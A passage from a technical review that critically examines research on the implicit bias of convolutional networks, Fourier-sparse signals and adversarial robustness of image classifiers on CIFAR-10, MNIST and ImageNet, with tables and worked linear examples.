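|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.48–0.49 | 0.25–0.30 | 0.60–0.66 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 0.59–0.60 | 0.19–0.23 | 0.62–0.63 |
| Imagenette, vision transformer | 0.53–0.56 | 0.21–0.23 | 0.56–0.59 |

Cosine similarity measures the overlap between an image's two maps, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for maps that differ only in scale. The two correlation measures compare whole collections of maps. IdCor estimates how many variables are needed to describe each collection and how many are needed to describe both together. If the joint number is smaller than the sum of the separate numbers, the collections share information.

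Basile and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of map are highly correlated. Permutation tests gave a p-value of 0.01 for every entry in the last column, so the correlations are unlikely to be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, the correlation persisted when they reduced the attack limit to 3/255 and 1/255.

However, correlated maps don't necessarily contain the same frequencies. If every adversarial map were the exact reverse of its essential map, one would still determine the other. The cosine similarities measure the overlap, and they indicate a partial match that varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.27 across CIFAR-10 images. Even unrelated maps would have a similarity above zero, because their entries are never negative and both kinds may favour low frequencies.

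Some of the correlation probably also comes from the experimental design. An attacked image is almost identical to the original, and the adversarial filter acts on the whole attacked image, not on the perturbation alone, so both maps describe how the same classifier responds to nearly the same image. Comparing two maps of the original image, trained towards different labels, would help show how much the attack itself contributes.

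The results provide little information about convolution, since the vision transformer's correlations are only slightly lower than the ResNet-18's. But they suggest that attacks and correct classification rely on somewhat different frequencies. In a further experiment, Basile and colleagues trained one filter per class to keep clean images correctly classified and restore the correct labels of attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, the filters trained on projected gradient descent raised accuracy under that attack from 0% to 54% but lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 74%. A filter scales the image and the perturbation equally at each frequency, so it could hardly have done this if attacks and correct classification depended on the same frequencies in the same proportions. Basile and colleagues caution that this isn't yet a defence, because an attacker who knows the filters could design new perturbations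 that bypass them.

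## Learning signals hidden in the Fourier spectrum of CIFAR-10

The spectrum of a trained network depends on both its architecture and its training images. These two influences are hard to separate because nobody knows exactly which frequencies in a photograph identify its class. Ortega Caro and colleagues therefore added their own signal to CIFAR-10, one that differs between classes and occupies a small share of the Fourier coefficients. They expected networks with a bias toward Fourier-sparse weights to benefit from it most.

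### Planting the signal

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 Fourier coefficients. For each of the ten classes, Ortega Caro and colleagues drew one random number per coefficient from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε = 0.25. They kept each number with probability ρ and set the rest to zero, so a pattern has about 307 nonzero values at ρ = 0.1 and about 614 at ρ = 0.2. They added each class's pattern to the Fourier coefficients of every training and test image in that class.

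The test images contain the patterns too, so a network that has learned them can classify a test image without recognising the object in it. If the network hasn't learned them, its accuracy should be about the same as on ordinary CIFAR-10.

The preprint describes this kind of signal as visually undetectable. That is plausible only if the Fourier transform omits the orthonormal scaling factor, as it probably does elsewhere in the study. Without that factor, the pattern at ρ = 0.1 would change pixel values by about 0.6 of an intensity step (root mean square). An orthonormal transform would make the change 20 steps, which is easy to see.

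The value of ρ may also understate the share of coefficients that a pattern occupies. The published formula draws every coefficient independently, but a real-valued image needs matching coefficients at paired frequencies. If the code discarded the imaginary part of the pixel values, each drawn coefficient would appear at both paired frequencies at half strength, and a pattern with ρ = 0.1 would occupy about 19% of the coefficients.

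### Convolutional networks gain much more

The table gives the test accuracy, averaged over five trials, of linear and nonlinear networks with the same architectures whose spectra the preprint compares.

| Network | No signal | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, linear | 40.8% | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Fully connected, nonlinear | 48.5% | 54.9% | 59.6% |
| Full-width, linear | 41.8% | 79.6% | 70.3% |
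| Full-width, nonlinear | 52.4% | 87.2% | 79.5% |
| Bounded-width, linear | 41.8% | 92.3% | 97.3% |
| Bounded-width, nonlinear | 56.7% | 97.8% | 98.8% |

At ρ = 0.1, the signal raises accuracy by 6 points in the nonlinear fully connected network, 35 in the full-width network and 41 in the bounded-width network. The linear networks rank in the same order. With the signal present, the standard deviation between trials is at most 1.4 points, so chance differences between training runs can't explain these gaps.

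Ortega Caro and colleagues conclude that nonlinear convolutional networks have the same bias toward sparsity in frequency that theory establishes for linear full-width networks. The results clearly show that convolutional networks learn the hidden signal more readily than fully connected ones, with or without activation functions. It is much less clear whether they do so because they minimise something like the Fourier-ℓ1 norm.

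### A sparser signal helps only the full-width networks

Comparing the two values of ρ tests the theory more specifically than the overall gains do. Halving ρ with ε unchanged removes about half the signal's energy and reduces its ℓ2 norm by 29%. But the largest coefficient shrinks by only about 6%, because the maximum of 307 Gaussian numbers is typically almost as large as the maximum of 614.

If the image contained only the pattern, the pattern's ℓ2 norm would determine the margin available to a network with an ℓ2 bias, and its largest coefficient would determine the margin available to one with a Fourier-ℓ1 bias. Halving ρ should therefore hurt fully connected networks and make little difference to full-width ones.

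The fully connected networks' gain falls from 12 to 4 points in the linear case and from 11 to 6 in the nonlinear case. The full-width networks instead become more accurate, by 9 points in the linear case and 8 in the nonlinear case. This result fits a bias toward Fourier sparsity better than any other in the experiment, and it appears in both linear and nonlinear networks.

The calculation predicts almost no change, so the size of the improvement still needs an explanation. Less overlap between the patterns may contribute. At ρ = 0.1, a typical class has about 119 coefficients that no other class uses, compared with about 82 at ρ = 0.2. A network that relies on a few coefficients may separate the classes more easily when they share fewer of them.

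The result could also be due to chance in which patterns were drawn. The preprint doesn't say whether each of the five trials used new patterns. If they all used the same ones, the reported spread doesn't include variation from the draw.

### Capacity or learning speed?

The linear fully connected network can represent the classifier with which the linear bounded-width convolutional network reaches 97.3%. The nonlinear fully connected network can too, because it can compute any weighted sum u as ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u). Copying a linear classifier for ten classes this way would take 20 of the nonlinear network's 2,700 hidden units.

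Capacity may matter more in the comparison between the two convolutional architectures. The preprint lists 3 channels for the full-width networks and "(3,32)" for the bounded-width ones, so some bounded-width networks may have had about ten times as many hidden units.

Learning speed is a more serious rival explanation. The usual classification loss is a convex function of a linear network's end-to-end weights, so it has no worse local minimum where training could end. Since some linear classifier reads the signal almost perfectly, a fully connected linear network that had minimised its training loss should read it well too. It could have memorised the training images instead, but a linear classifier has little capacity to memorise 50,000 images with 3,072 values each. The network's accuracy of 53.3% at ρ = 0.2 therefore suggests that training stopped well before the minimum.

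The training schedule makes this plausible. In the journal version, Caro and colleagues describe a learning rate that decays by a factor of 0.3 each epoch and returns to its maximum once a network has trained for at least 20 epochs. If they multiplied the rate by 0.3 after every epoch, the first 20 epochs would amount to about 1.4 epochs at the full rate.

They also tuned learning rates only roughly. They started at 0.1 and changed the rate by a factor of 10 or 50 if training visibly failed, usually because a network stayed at chance accuracy. The preprint lists rates of 0.002 for full-width networks and 0.01 for fully connected ones, so a higher rate does not explain why the full-width networks learned the signal better than the fully connected ones. It lists both values for bounded-width networks, so a fivefold difference in learning rate could account for part of their lead over the full-width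 networks.

The result is still informative even though training was unfinished, because the growth dynamics that produce the Fourier-ℓ1 bias in the limit could also help a full-width network learn a sparse signal early in training. But differences in learning speed don't show which norm the network would minimise in that limit.

### The ranking does not match Fourier sparsity

The bounded-width networks gain the most accuracy from the signal at both values of ρ. If this gain measured Fourier sparsity, they should gain the least, because their weights were the densest in the linear comparison, and the full-width networks should gain the most.

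The linear theory doesn't predict this order either. Ortega Caro and colleagues adapt it to bounded-width networks by finding the smallest sum of squared layer weights that can produce a given classifier w when every kernel must be zero outside a small window. Narrowing the window leaves fewer ways to produce w, so this penalty on w cannot decrease. For two layers, the penalty is generally no longer equivalent to the Fourier-ℓ1 norm once the kernel is narrower than the image. This result doesn't imply that a small kernel makes a Fourier-sparse signal easier to learn.

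Ortega Caro and colleagues expect small kernels to make the weights less sparse, so some other property of small shared kernels must explain the bounded-width networks' success. One possible explanation is that a small shared kernel has few weights, each receiving gradients from every position in the image, so training may quickly turn the kernel into a filter that strengthens faint high-frequency detail.

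A useful control would plant equally strong patterns in a random subset of pixels instead of frequencies. A network biased specifically toward Fourier-sparse features should do worse with these patterns, while one that learns any faint signal quickly should do well with both kinds. Caro and colleagues suggest extending the work to other bases but don't report such a test. It would also help to check whether the end-to-end weights become concentrated at the planted frequencies, since the preprint reports only accuracy for these networks.

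### Signals limited to low, medium or high frequencies

The journal version reports a different experiment, in which the class patterns fill a whole band of low, medium or high frequencies. Caro and colleagues describe all the networks in this table as linear:

| Linear network | Hidden layers | No signal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width | 1 | 39.8% | 100% | 41.03% | 41.38% |
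| Full-width | 3 | 40.1% | 100% | 39.80% | 40.97% |
| Bounded-width | 1 | 41.8% | 100% | 49.99% | 53.60% |
| Bounded-width | 3 | 42.5% | 100% | 94.17% | 98.47% |
| Locally connected | 1 | 40.7% | 100% | 44.39% | 46.23% |
| Locally connected | 3 | 42.2% | 100% | 47.36% | 54.73% |

Every network learns the low-frequency signal perfectly. In the other two bands, the bounded-width network with three hidden layers almost solves the task, while the full-width networks hardly improve. The locally connected networks gain between 4 and 13 points, so small patches without shared weights are not enough to produce the large gains. This is consistent with the spectra of these architectures.

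The experiment supports the narrower claim that networks with small shared kernels learn high-frequency signals more easily than the alternatives tested, but it fits poorly with the claim about sparsity. The Fourier-ℓ1 norm treats all frequencies alike, so it doesn't explain why a full-width network would ignore a useful signal at medium or high frequencies. Extra layers should also strengthen the full-width network's bias toward sparsity, but they don't help it here. A caption in the journal version nevertheless states that both full-width and bounded-width networks take more advantage of the hidden signals.

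Comparing architectures within a band is safer than comparing results across bands, because a band with more coefficients contains a stronger signal and the main text gives neither ε nor the band boundaries. The patterns also fill their bands completely, so this experiment doesn't test how well a network finds a few useful coefficients among many.

Full-width networks may learn mainly from low frequencies, which would reconcile the two experiments. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a full-width kernel could grow large there first and speed up the final layer's learning at those frequencies. A random subset of coefficients includes some low-frequency ones, which would explain why full-width networks benefit from that signal but not from the medium- and high-frequency signals. A small kernel can't select such a narrow band, so its growth would also speed up learning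 at higher frequencies. This explanation is untested, and it doesn't by itself account for the large effect of depth in bounded-width networks.

### What changed in the journal version

The journal's main text leaves out the experiment with random subsets, and its table for the band experiment has no fully connected networks. It therefore lacks the comparison between convolutional and fully connected networks that the theory addresses. Caro and colleagues still conclude that the planted signals show that the bias extends to nonlinear networks. This conclusion rests on the nonlinear results in the preprint, since the linear results in the table can't support it.

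Some baseline accuracies also differ from those in the preprint's general list. The full-width linear network with three hidden layers has 40.1% instead of 36%, and the locally connected one with a single hidden layer has 40.7% instead of 35%. The table doesn't include the spread between trials.

Two of the average gains in the text don't match the table. Across the medium and high bands, the text gives 1.5% for full-width networks and about 13% for locally connected ones, but the averages calculated from the table are 0.8 and 6.7 points. For bounded-width networks, the text's figure of about 31% is close to the table's 31.9 points. The architectures rank in the same order either way.

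### Learning the signal can create a weakness

Neither experiment measures robustness, and a network that relies on the planted signal may be easier to attack. An attacker could subtract the pattern for an image's true class and add the pattern for another class. At ρ = 0.1, the largest Fourier coefficient of this change would typically be about 0.9. If the transform omits the orthonormal factor, this equals about 7/255 in orthonormal units, just under the 8/255 limit that Faghri and colleagues used for their Fourier-ℓ∞ attack.

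A nonlinear bounded-width network with 97.8% accuracy would probably classify most images according to the false signal. A fully connected network that had barely learned the patterns would be less sensitive to this change, although other perturbations of the same size might cause it to misclassify images. A large gain in accuracy from the signal therefore doesn't imply a large Fourier-ℓ∞ margin.

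## Spatial attacks on convolutional and fully connected networks

In the linear theory, a convolutional network's large Fourier-ℓ∞ margin usually comes at the expense of its ℓ2 margin, which is smaller than a fully connected network's. If nonlinear networks behave the same way, ordinary ℓ2 attacks should fool convolutional networks more easily. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Ge, Singla and colleagues, 2021) reports this result in several experiments, but attributes it to shift invariance, which means that a network gives the same answer when the whole image moves. The shifts in the paper are circular, so pixels that leave one edge return at the opposite edge.

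### One image per class

Ge and colleagues' simplest problem has two classes with one image each, a white dot on a grey background and a black dot on the same background. They trained a fully connected network and a shift-invariant convolutional network to tell the two apart. The convolutional network gets its invariance from global average pooling, which averages each filter's responses over the image. They then measured robustness with DDN, an attack that searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes a network's classification.

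Fooling the fully connected network required a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm close to 1, the difference between the dot and the background. Fooling the convolutional network required a norm of only about 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels, so its robustness fell steeply as the images grew.

The linear case gives the same numbers. Subtracting the grey background leaves one image with +1 at a single pixel, the other with −1 at that pixel, and both with 0 elsewhere. An unrestricted linear classifier can put all its weight on this pixel, for an ℓ2 margin of 1. No classifier can have a larger margin, because the two images are an ℓ2 distance of 2 apart.

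A shift-invariant linear classifier also has to be right when the dot is anywhere else. With the white dot at pixel p, the score is w[p], so the margin is the smallest w[p] divided by ‖w‖₂. Making one weight larger than the rest only increases the norm, so the best choice is to make all the weights equal. The classifier then sees only the mean brightness, and its margin is 1/√d. For an MNIST image of 28×28 pixels, this is 1/28, or 0.036. The attacker only has to subtract 1/784 from every pixel. (Ge and colleagues define the margin as the gap between the classes, so their values are twice as large.)

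They prove a similar result for any training set. If a linear classifier puts every shift of an image on the same side of its boundary, the average of those shifts is on that side too. This average is a uniform image with the original's mean brightness, so a classifier that does this for every image can separate two classes only if every image in one class has a higher mean brightness than every image in the other.

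### Why the nonlinear network is also fragile

A network with activation functions can use more than mean brightness. For example, a classifier that compares its input with every shifted copy of both training images and picks the nearest is shift-invariant. Its ℓ2 margin is 0.71 at any image size, half the √2 distance between a white dot at one pixel and a black dot at another. Shift invariance alone therefore reduces the margin by less than a third. The rest of the reduction depends on which shift-invariant classifier training finds.

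Ge and colleagues show that training a two-layer convolutional network produces a fragile classifier in the limit of infinite width. In this limit, a network predicts by comparing its input with each training image through a fixed similarity function, called a kernel. The two training images are x and −x, so the prediction for an input z depends on its similarity to x minus its similarity to −x. The nonlinear parts of the two similarities are equal and cancel. For the fully connected network, this leaves a multiple of z·x, which is the linear classifier with margin 1. The convolutional network averages the difference over all pairs of image patches, which leaves the sum of z's pixels times the sum of x's pixels, so it classifies by mean brightness despite its nonlinear activation functions.

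The proof assumes a squared loss and training images that are exact negatives of each other, so it doesn't extend to ordinary datasets. The networks in the experiment had finite width, but the convolutional one still followed the 1/√d prediction.

### How this differs from the Fourier-ℓ∞ theorem

The networks in the Fourier-ℓ∞ theorem don't pool. They end in an unrestricted linear layer, with a separate weight for each position, so they aren't shift-invariant and can represent every linear classifier. The one-pixel problem at MNIST size shows how much this matters:

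| End-to-end weights | Fourier-ℓ∞ margin | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the dot's pixel only | 0.036 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal on all pixels | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.0013 |

A single pixel has equal magnitude at every frequency, so no frequency is more useful than another. Both classifiers have the largest possible Fourier-ℓ∞ margin, so the theorem favours neither. In a two-layer linear convolutional network, all frequencies grow at the same rate, so the initial weights determine the final mixture. For a single filter with random Gaussian initial weights, these growth rates imply an ℓ2 margin of about 0.7 at any image size. The Fourier-ℓ∞ bias therefore doesn't explain the drop to 1/28, which requires the pooling layer.

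In both theories, convolution can reduce ℓ2 robustness. Ge and colleagues attribute this reduction to a restriction on the classifiers a network can represent, while in the Fourier-ℓ∞ theorem it depends on which of all linear classifiers gradient descent finds. Evidence that shift-invariant networks are fragile is therefore not evidence of a Fourier-ℓ∞ bias.

The choice of final layer also matters in practical networks. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that replacing dense layers with global average pooling cut the average relative loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05 on ImageNet. This result concerns robustness to image shifts, not to adversarial perturbations.

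### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Ge and colleagues compared fully connected ReLU networks with convolutional networks that had one convolution layer, circular padding and global average pooling. They trained each network for 20 epochs and attacked it using projected gradient descent in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Accuracy on unmodified images was similar, but the fully connected networks were more robust, especially to large perturbations. The paper plots these results as curves without giving the numerical values. The attack used only ten steps and one random restart, so the curves may overstate the robustness of either type of network.

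A second MNIST experiment isolates shift invariance better. Every network had 1,000 filters of 28×28 pixels, and only the amount of circular padding varied. Without padding, each filter fits the image in only one position, so the network is a fully connected one with 1,000 hidden units. More padding lets the filters slide further before the network averages their responses. The table shows how often each network's prediction stayed the same when the image moved by a random amount.

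| Padding | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer after a shift | 18% | 18% | 15% | 22% | 30% | 38% | 71% | 98% |

The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to both attacks. All the networks had the same number and size of filters, so this is good evidence that combining convolution with pooling reduces spatial robustness. The kernels are full-width, as in the Fourier-ℓ∞ theorem, but none of the networks has the theorem's architecture, because those that slide their filters also average the responses. Replacing the average with an unrestricted linear layer at full padding would provide the missing comparison.

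Ge and colleagues trained five ResNets, AlexNet (an early convolutional network that ends in dense layers) and a sparse fully connected network on CIFAR-10. The ResNets' predictions stayed the same after more than 75% of shifts, compared with 35% for AlexNet and 29% for the fully connected network. AlexNet and the fully connected network were less accurate on clean images, but their accuracy fell much more slowly as the attacks grew stronger.

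AlexNet's result suggests that shift invariance matters more than convolution itself. But the networks also differ in depth, clean accuracy and training method, any of which could affect robustness. The same problem applies to the SVHN comparison, where ResNets had much higher clean accuracy than fully connected networks but lower accuracy under attack. On ImageNet, AlexNet was again the least shift-invariant of the convolutional networks compared and the most robust. It was more robust even than VGG networks without batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations, which some researchers had thought caused adversarial fragility.

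### Data on which convolution helps

Shift invariance doesn't always reduce robustness. Ge and colleagues built two synthetic datasets from vectors of 2,000 numbers, with n vectors in each class. In one dataset, the vectors were random and orthogonal. In the other, they were sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. The table gives the average ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example. The last column gives 1/√(2n), the largest average distance any linear classifier could reach, assuming every vector has length 1.

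| n | Random, fully connected | Random, convolutional | Waves, fully connected | Waves, convolutional | Linear limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.113 | 0.033 | 0.129 | 0.272 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.083 | 0.029 | 0.126 | 0.251 | 0.071 |
| 200 | 0.060 | 0.024 | 0.103 | 0.326 | 0.050 |

On the random vectors, the fully connected network's distances are close to the linear limit, as expected if its bias toward a large ℓ2 margin persists with ReLU. The convolutional network is much less robust, as in the one-pixel problem.

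On the waves, the convolutional network is two to three times as robust as the fully connected one. No linear network could produce this result, because a fully connected linear network always has the largest ℓ2 margin. Every wave also has zero mean, so a shift-invariant linear classifier couldn't separate the classes. The convolutional network must rely on its activation functions, so the ℓ2 ranking from the linear theory is unreliable for nonlinear networks.

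Ge and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the shifts of a single random vector can span all 2,000 dimensions, whereas every shift of a wave is a combination of the sine and cosine at the same frequency. To separate the effect of dimension from that of the margin, they moved the classes apart by giving all the vectors in a class a shared component of size p, then trained fully connected networks on these vectors. At p = 0, the average distance fell from 0.106 to 0.060 as n rose from 50 to 200. At p = 0.3, it fell only from 0.181 to 0.170. They tentatively conclude that shift invariance lowers robustness by shrinking the margin that the data allow.

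### Does longer training make a network more robust?

Ge and colleagues trained their image classifiers for 20 to 200 epochs, but the theory describes the limit of infinite training. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied what happens in between. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a constant c multiplies its output by a power of c. Both convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks have this property if they have no bias terms.

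Scaling up the weights of a homogeneous network can make its scores arbitrarily large, so Lyu and Li track the normalised margin. This is the smallest gap, over the training images, between the score of the correct class and the highest competing score, divided in their main experiments by the product of the layers' ℓ2 norms. They prove that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training image is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases under gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights approach a stationary point of the problem of maximising this margin, though not necessarily the global maximum.

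For the two-layer linear network in the Fourier-ℓ∞ theorem, the normalised margin is a constant times the Fourier-ℓ∞ margin if the two layers have matching strengths at every frequency. In a ReLU network, the normalised margin has no such simple relation to a distance in the input, so Lyu and Li had to measure robustness separately.

They trained a convolutional network on MNIST with two convolution layers, max-pooling and two fully connected layers. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, it fitted the training set after about 100 epochs, and the normalised margin then grew slowly to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 epochs. Growth is slow because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls, so they also tried increasing the learning rate as the loss falls. This brought the normalised margin to about 1.2 × 10⁻³ in the same number of epochs. The table shows training under this schedule for the network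 with bias terms only in its first layer.

| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.57 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.95 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.30 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 4.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 11.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.1% |

Lyu and Li attacked all five versions with the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation. On training images, each successive version was more robust to perturbations with an ℓ2 norm below 0.3. Robustness to larger perturbations increased up to epoch 935, but the last version, trained for 10,000 epochs, was sometimes no better than earlier ones, though it was clearly better than the first. On test images, the five versions were almost equally robust to perturbations below 0.2. Longer training helped only against larger perturbations, where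 the last version was clearly better than the first.

Robustness grew by a smaller factor than the normalised margin, which more than doubled between epochs 935 and 10,000. Lyu and Li suggest that the network also became more sensitive to its input. An image's distance from the boundary is at least its normalised margin divided by a bound on how fast the normalised scores can change with the input, and this bound may have grown during training.

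The experiment bears on the optimality claim because it suggests that ordinary training stops far from the limit. The normalised margin grew 21-fold after the network already classified every training image correctly. At the constant learning rate, even 10,000 epochs brought the margin only slightly past the value in the table's third row. Unfinished training could therefore explain more of a standard network's poor Fourier-ℓ∞ robustness than the small gap in the linear control experiment suggests.

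The improvement in ℓ2 robustness, however, is little evidence for or against a Fourier-ℓ∞ bias. In the four-pixel example, the linear convolutional network's ℓ2 margin eventually falls towards 4 while its Fourier-ℓ∞ margin is still rising. Attacking the same five versions in the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm would be a more direct test. On CIFAR-10, Lyu and Li found that the normalised margin of a VGG network also kept growing, but they didn't measure its robustness.

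### Later evidence and an objection

Other studies also find that robustness can improve after a network has fitted its training data. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of convolutional network on seven datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured robustness with DeepFool, which estimates the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, relative to the size of the image. From near-zero training error to the end of training, this measure rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245. The mean is far above the median, so a few combinations of network and dataset account for most of the average gain. They also used weight decay, an explicit penalty on large weights, so implicit bias may not be the only cause.

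They link the improvement to neural collapse, in which the last-layer features of all images in a class converge to a single point. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) calls the connection unclear, because robust training with TRADES produced no collapse.

*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) uses the term "delayed robustness" for networks becoming robust long after they fit the data. Its experiments include a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports the same delay on MNIST for a network without convolutions, tested with AutoAttack. The effect is therefore not specific to convolution, and explaining it doesn't require a bias in the Fourier spectrum.

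*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) builds on Lyu and Li's theorem to study two-layer ReLU networks. It shows that for datasets meeting certain conditions, every stationary point of the margin problem is a non-robust network, even though robust networks exist, and making the network wider doesn't help. A larger normalised margin therefore doesn't guarantee robustness in a nonlinear network, and the MNIST improvement is an empirical finding that need not hold for other data.

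Even where the classifier that training converges to is robust, standard training may take impractically long to approach it. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that, for linear classifiers, standard training and ℓ2 adversarial training both converge to the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin. After T steps, the remaining error shrinks like 1/log T for standard training and roughly like 1/√T for adversarial training. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 22,000 steps of standard training or 100 steps of adversarial training. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) similarly finds that standard gradient descent may need exponentially many steps to reach a large margin, while adversarial training needs only polynomially many.

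If something similar holds for nonlinear networks and the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm, the adversarially trained RobustBench networks may have outperformed the standard network partly because they were closer to their limit.

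## Which assumptions of the theory a standard network breaks

The theorem behind the Fourier-ℓ∞ prediction describes a network with two layers, one input channel, full-width kernels, circular padding and no activation function, trained by gradient descent to separate two classes. The standard WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 has 28 layers, three colour channels, small kernels, activation functions and ten classes. Some of these differences only change which perturbations the network should resist best, so a modified attack could still test the theory, but for others there is no known prediction.

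### More than two layers

With L layers, the penalty on the end-to-end weights is ‖F(w)‖ₚ with p = 2/L, which is not a norm when L exceeds two. No attack then matches the penalty, and minimising it can lower the Fourier-ℓ∞ margin. This happens in the four-pixel example when a second training point is added, so that the points are (3, 1, 3, 1) and (3, −1, 3, −1), both labelled +1. The first has brightness coefficient 4 and stripe coefficient 2, and the second has brightness 2 and stripe 4. The table gives the penalty after scaling the weights so that both points score at least 1.

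| End-to-end weights | Fourier-ℓ∞ margin | Penalty, 2 layers | Penalty, 3 layers | Penalty, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0), brightness and stripe equally | 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1), brightness only | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1), stripe only | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The most robust classifier has the smallest penalty with two or three layers, but with four layers the single-frequency classifiers have a smaller penalty, although their margin is a third lower. A fully connected linear network converges to (1, 0, 1, 0), so a four-layer convolutional network that minimised its penalty would be less robust to Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks than a fully connected one. Depth can therefore reverse the architecture claim even without activation functions. It may not do so in this example, because all three classifiers are stationary points of the penalties for deeper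 networks and, under the theorem, training can end at any of them.

If the most robust linear classifier uses m Fourier coefficients and has margin γ, the global minimum (the classifier with the smallest L-layer penalty) has margin at least m^(1−L/2)γ. This follows from setting p = 2/L in the inequalities ‖v‖₁ ≤ ‖v‖ₚ ≤ m^(1/p−1)‖v‖₁, which hold for any v with m nonzero entries when p is below 1. With m = 100, the guaranteed margin is γ/10 for three layers and 10⁻²⁶γ for 28 layers.

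An explicit penalty doesn't restore the guarantee. Faghri and colleagues point out that the theorem linking a very weak penalty to the largest margin requires a convex norm, which excludes p below 1. Skip connections also invalidate the simple product that leads to the exponent 2/L, because a linear layer with a skip connection multiplies each frequency by one plus its own coefficient.

### Small kernels

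*Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm* (Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar, 2022) studies two-layer linear networks with kernels of any width. It considers the smallest sum of squared layer weights that can produce given end-to-end weights. For inputs with one channel, it proves that this minimum doesn't depend on the number of filters and is a norm of the end-to-end weights for every kernel width.

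Every norm has a dual, so each kernel width has a matching attack. A network with kernel u and final weights v changes its score by v·(u⋆δ) in response to a perturbation δ, where ⋆ is convolution. For a fixed sum of squared weights, the largest possible change is proportional to

max ‖u⋆δ‖₂ over all kernels u of width K with ‖u‖₂ = 1.

The matching attack limits the strongest response that any permitted kernel can have to the perturbation. If training finds the weights with the smallest cost, no linear classifier resists such attacks better than the trained network. Existing theorems don't guarantee that training finds these weights, because for general kernel widths they prove only that it converges to a stationary point.

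With a one-pixel kernel, the attack is limited in the ℓ2 norm. A full-width kernel can isolate a single frequency, which gives a limit in the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm. A 3×3 kernel responds to broad ranges of frequencies, so the limit applies to the energy in each range instead of to each coefficient. This allows a strong wave at a single frequency, which the Fourier-ℓ∞ limit would rule out.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also bound the penalty on w for intermediate kernel widths K. Up to constant factors, it lies between 1/√K times the ℓ2 norm of w and the full ℓ2 norm, and also between the Fourier-ℓ1 norm of w and √(D/K) times that norm, where D is the number of input pixels. The penalty on single-pixel weights is the same for every kernel width, whereas the penalty on uniform weights shrinks by a factor of √K as the kernel widens.

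For a 3×3 kernel on a greyscale image of CIFAR size, K is 9 and D is 1,024. The bounds then guarantee that a linear network that minimises the cost has at least a third of the largest possible ℓ2 margin, but only about an eleventh of the largest possible Fourier-ℓ∞ margin. These are worst-case figures, so the actual margins may be larger. They suggest that, for ordinary kernels, the linear theory predicts something closer to ℓ2 robustness than to Fourier-ℓ∞ robustness.

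### Colour images

Three input channels change the prediction even when the kernels are full-width. Each channel has its own kernel, but the channels share the final layer. In a network with one filter, the end-to-end coefficient of channel r at a given frequency is aᵣ = uᵣv, where uᵣ is that channel's kernel coefficient and v is the shared final coefficient. For fixed a₁, a₂ and a₃, the smallest possible value of |v|² + |u₁|² + |u₂|² + |u₃|² is 2√(|a₁|² + |a₂|² + |a₃|²).

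Summing over frequencies gives the penalty that Jagadeesan and colleagues derive:

2 Σₖ √(|W₁[k]|² + |W₂[k]|² + |W₃[k]|²),

where Wᵣ[k] is the end-to-end coefficient of channel r at frequency k. They prove that additional filters can't lower it. The penalty encourages the network to use few frequencies, but not to use few channels at each frequency.

The matching attack follows from the same duality argument as before. At each frequency, the attacker chooses three coefficients, and their effect on the score is an inner product with the three weights. If the perturbation's coefficients have a combined ℓ2 norm of at most ε, the greatest damage is ε times the ℓ2 norm of the weights at that frequency. The attack therefore has to satisfy

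√(|δ₁[k]|² + |δ₂[k]|² + |δ₃[k]|²) ≤ ε at every frequency k,

where δᵣ[k] is the perturbation's coefficient in channel r. Jagadeesan and colleagues don't discuss attacks, but the same constraint appears on the dual variables in their proof.

Limiting each channel separately is therefore not the exact test for colour images. For example, a training image might have coefficients 2, 2 and 1 in its three channels at a single frequency, and zero elsewhere.

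| Weights in the three channels | Margin, channels limited together | Margin, channels limited separately |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 1), the network's solution | 3 | 1.8 |
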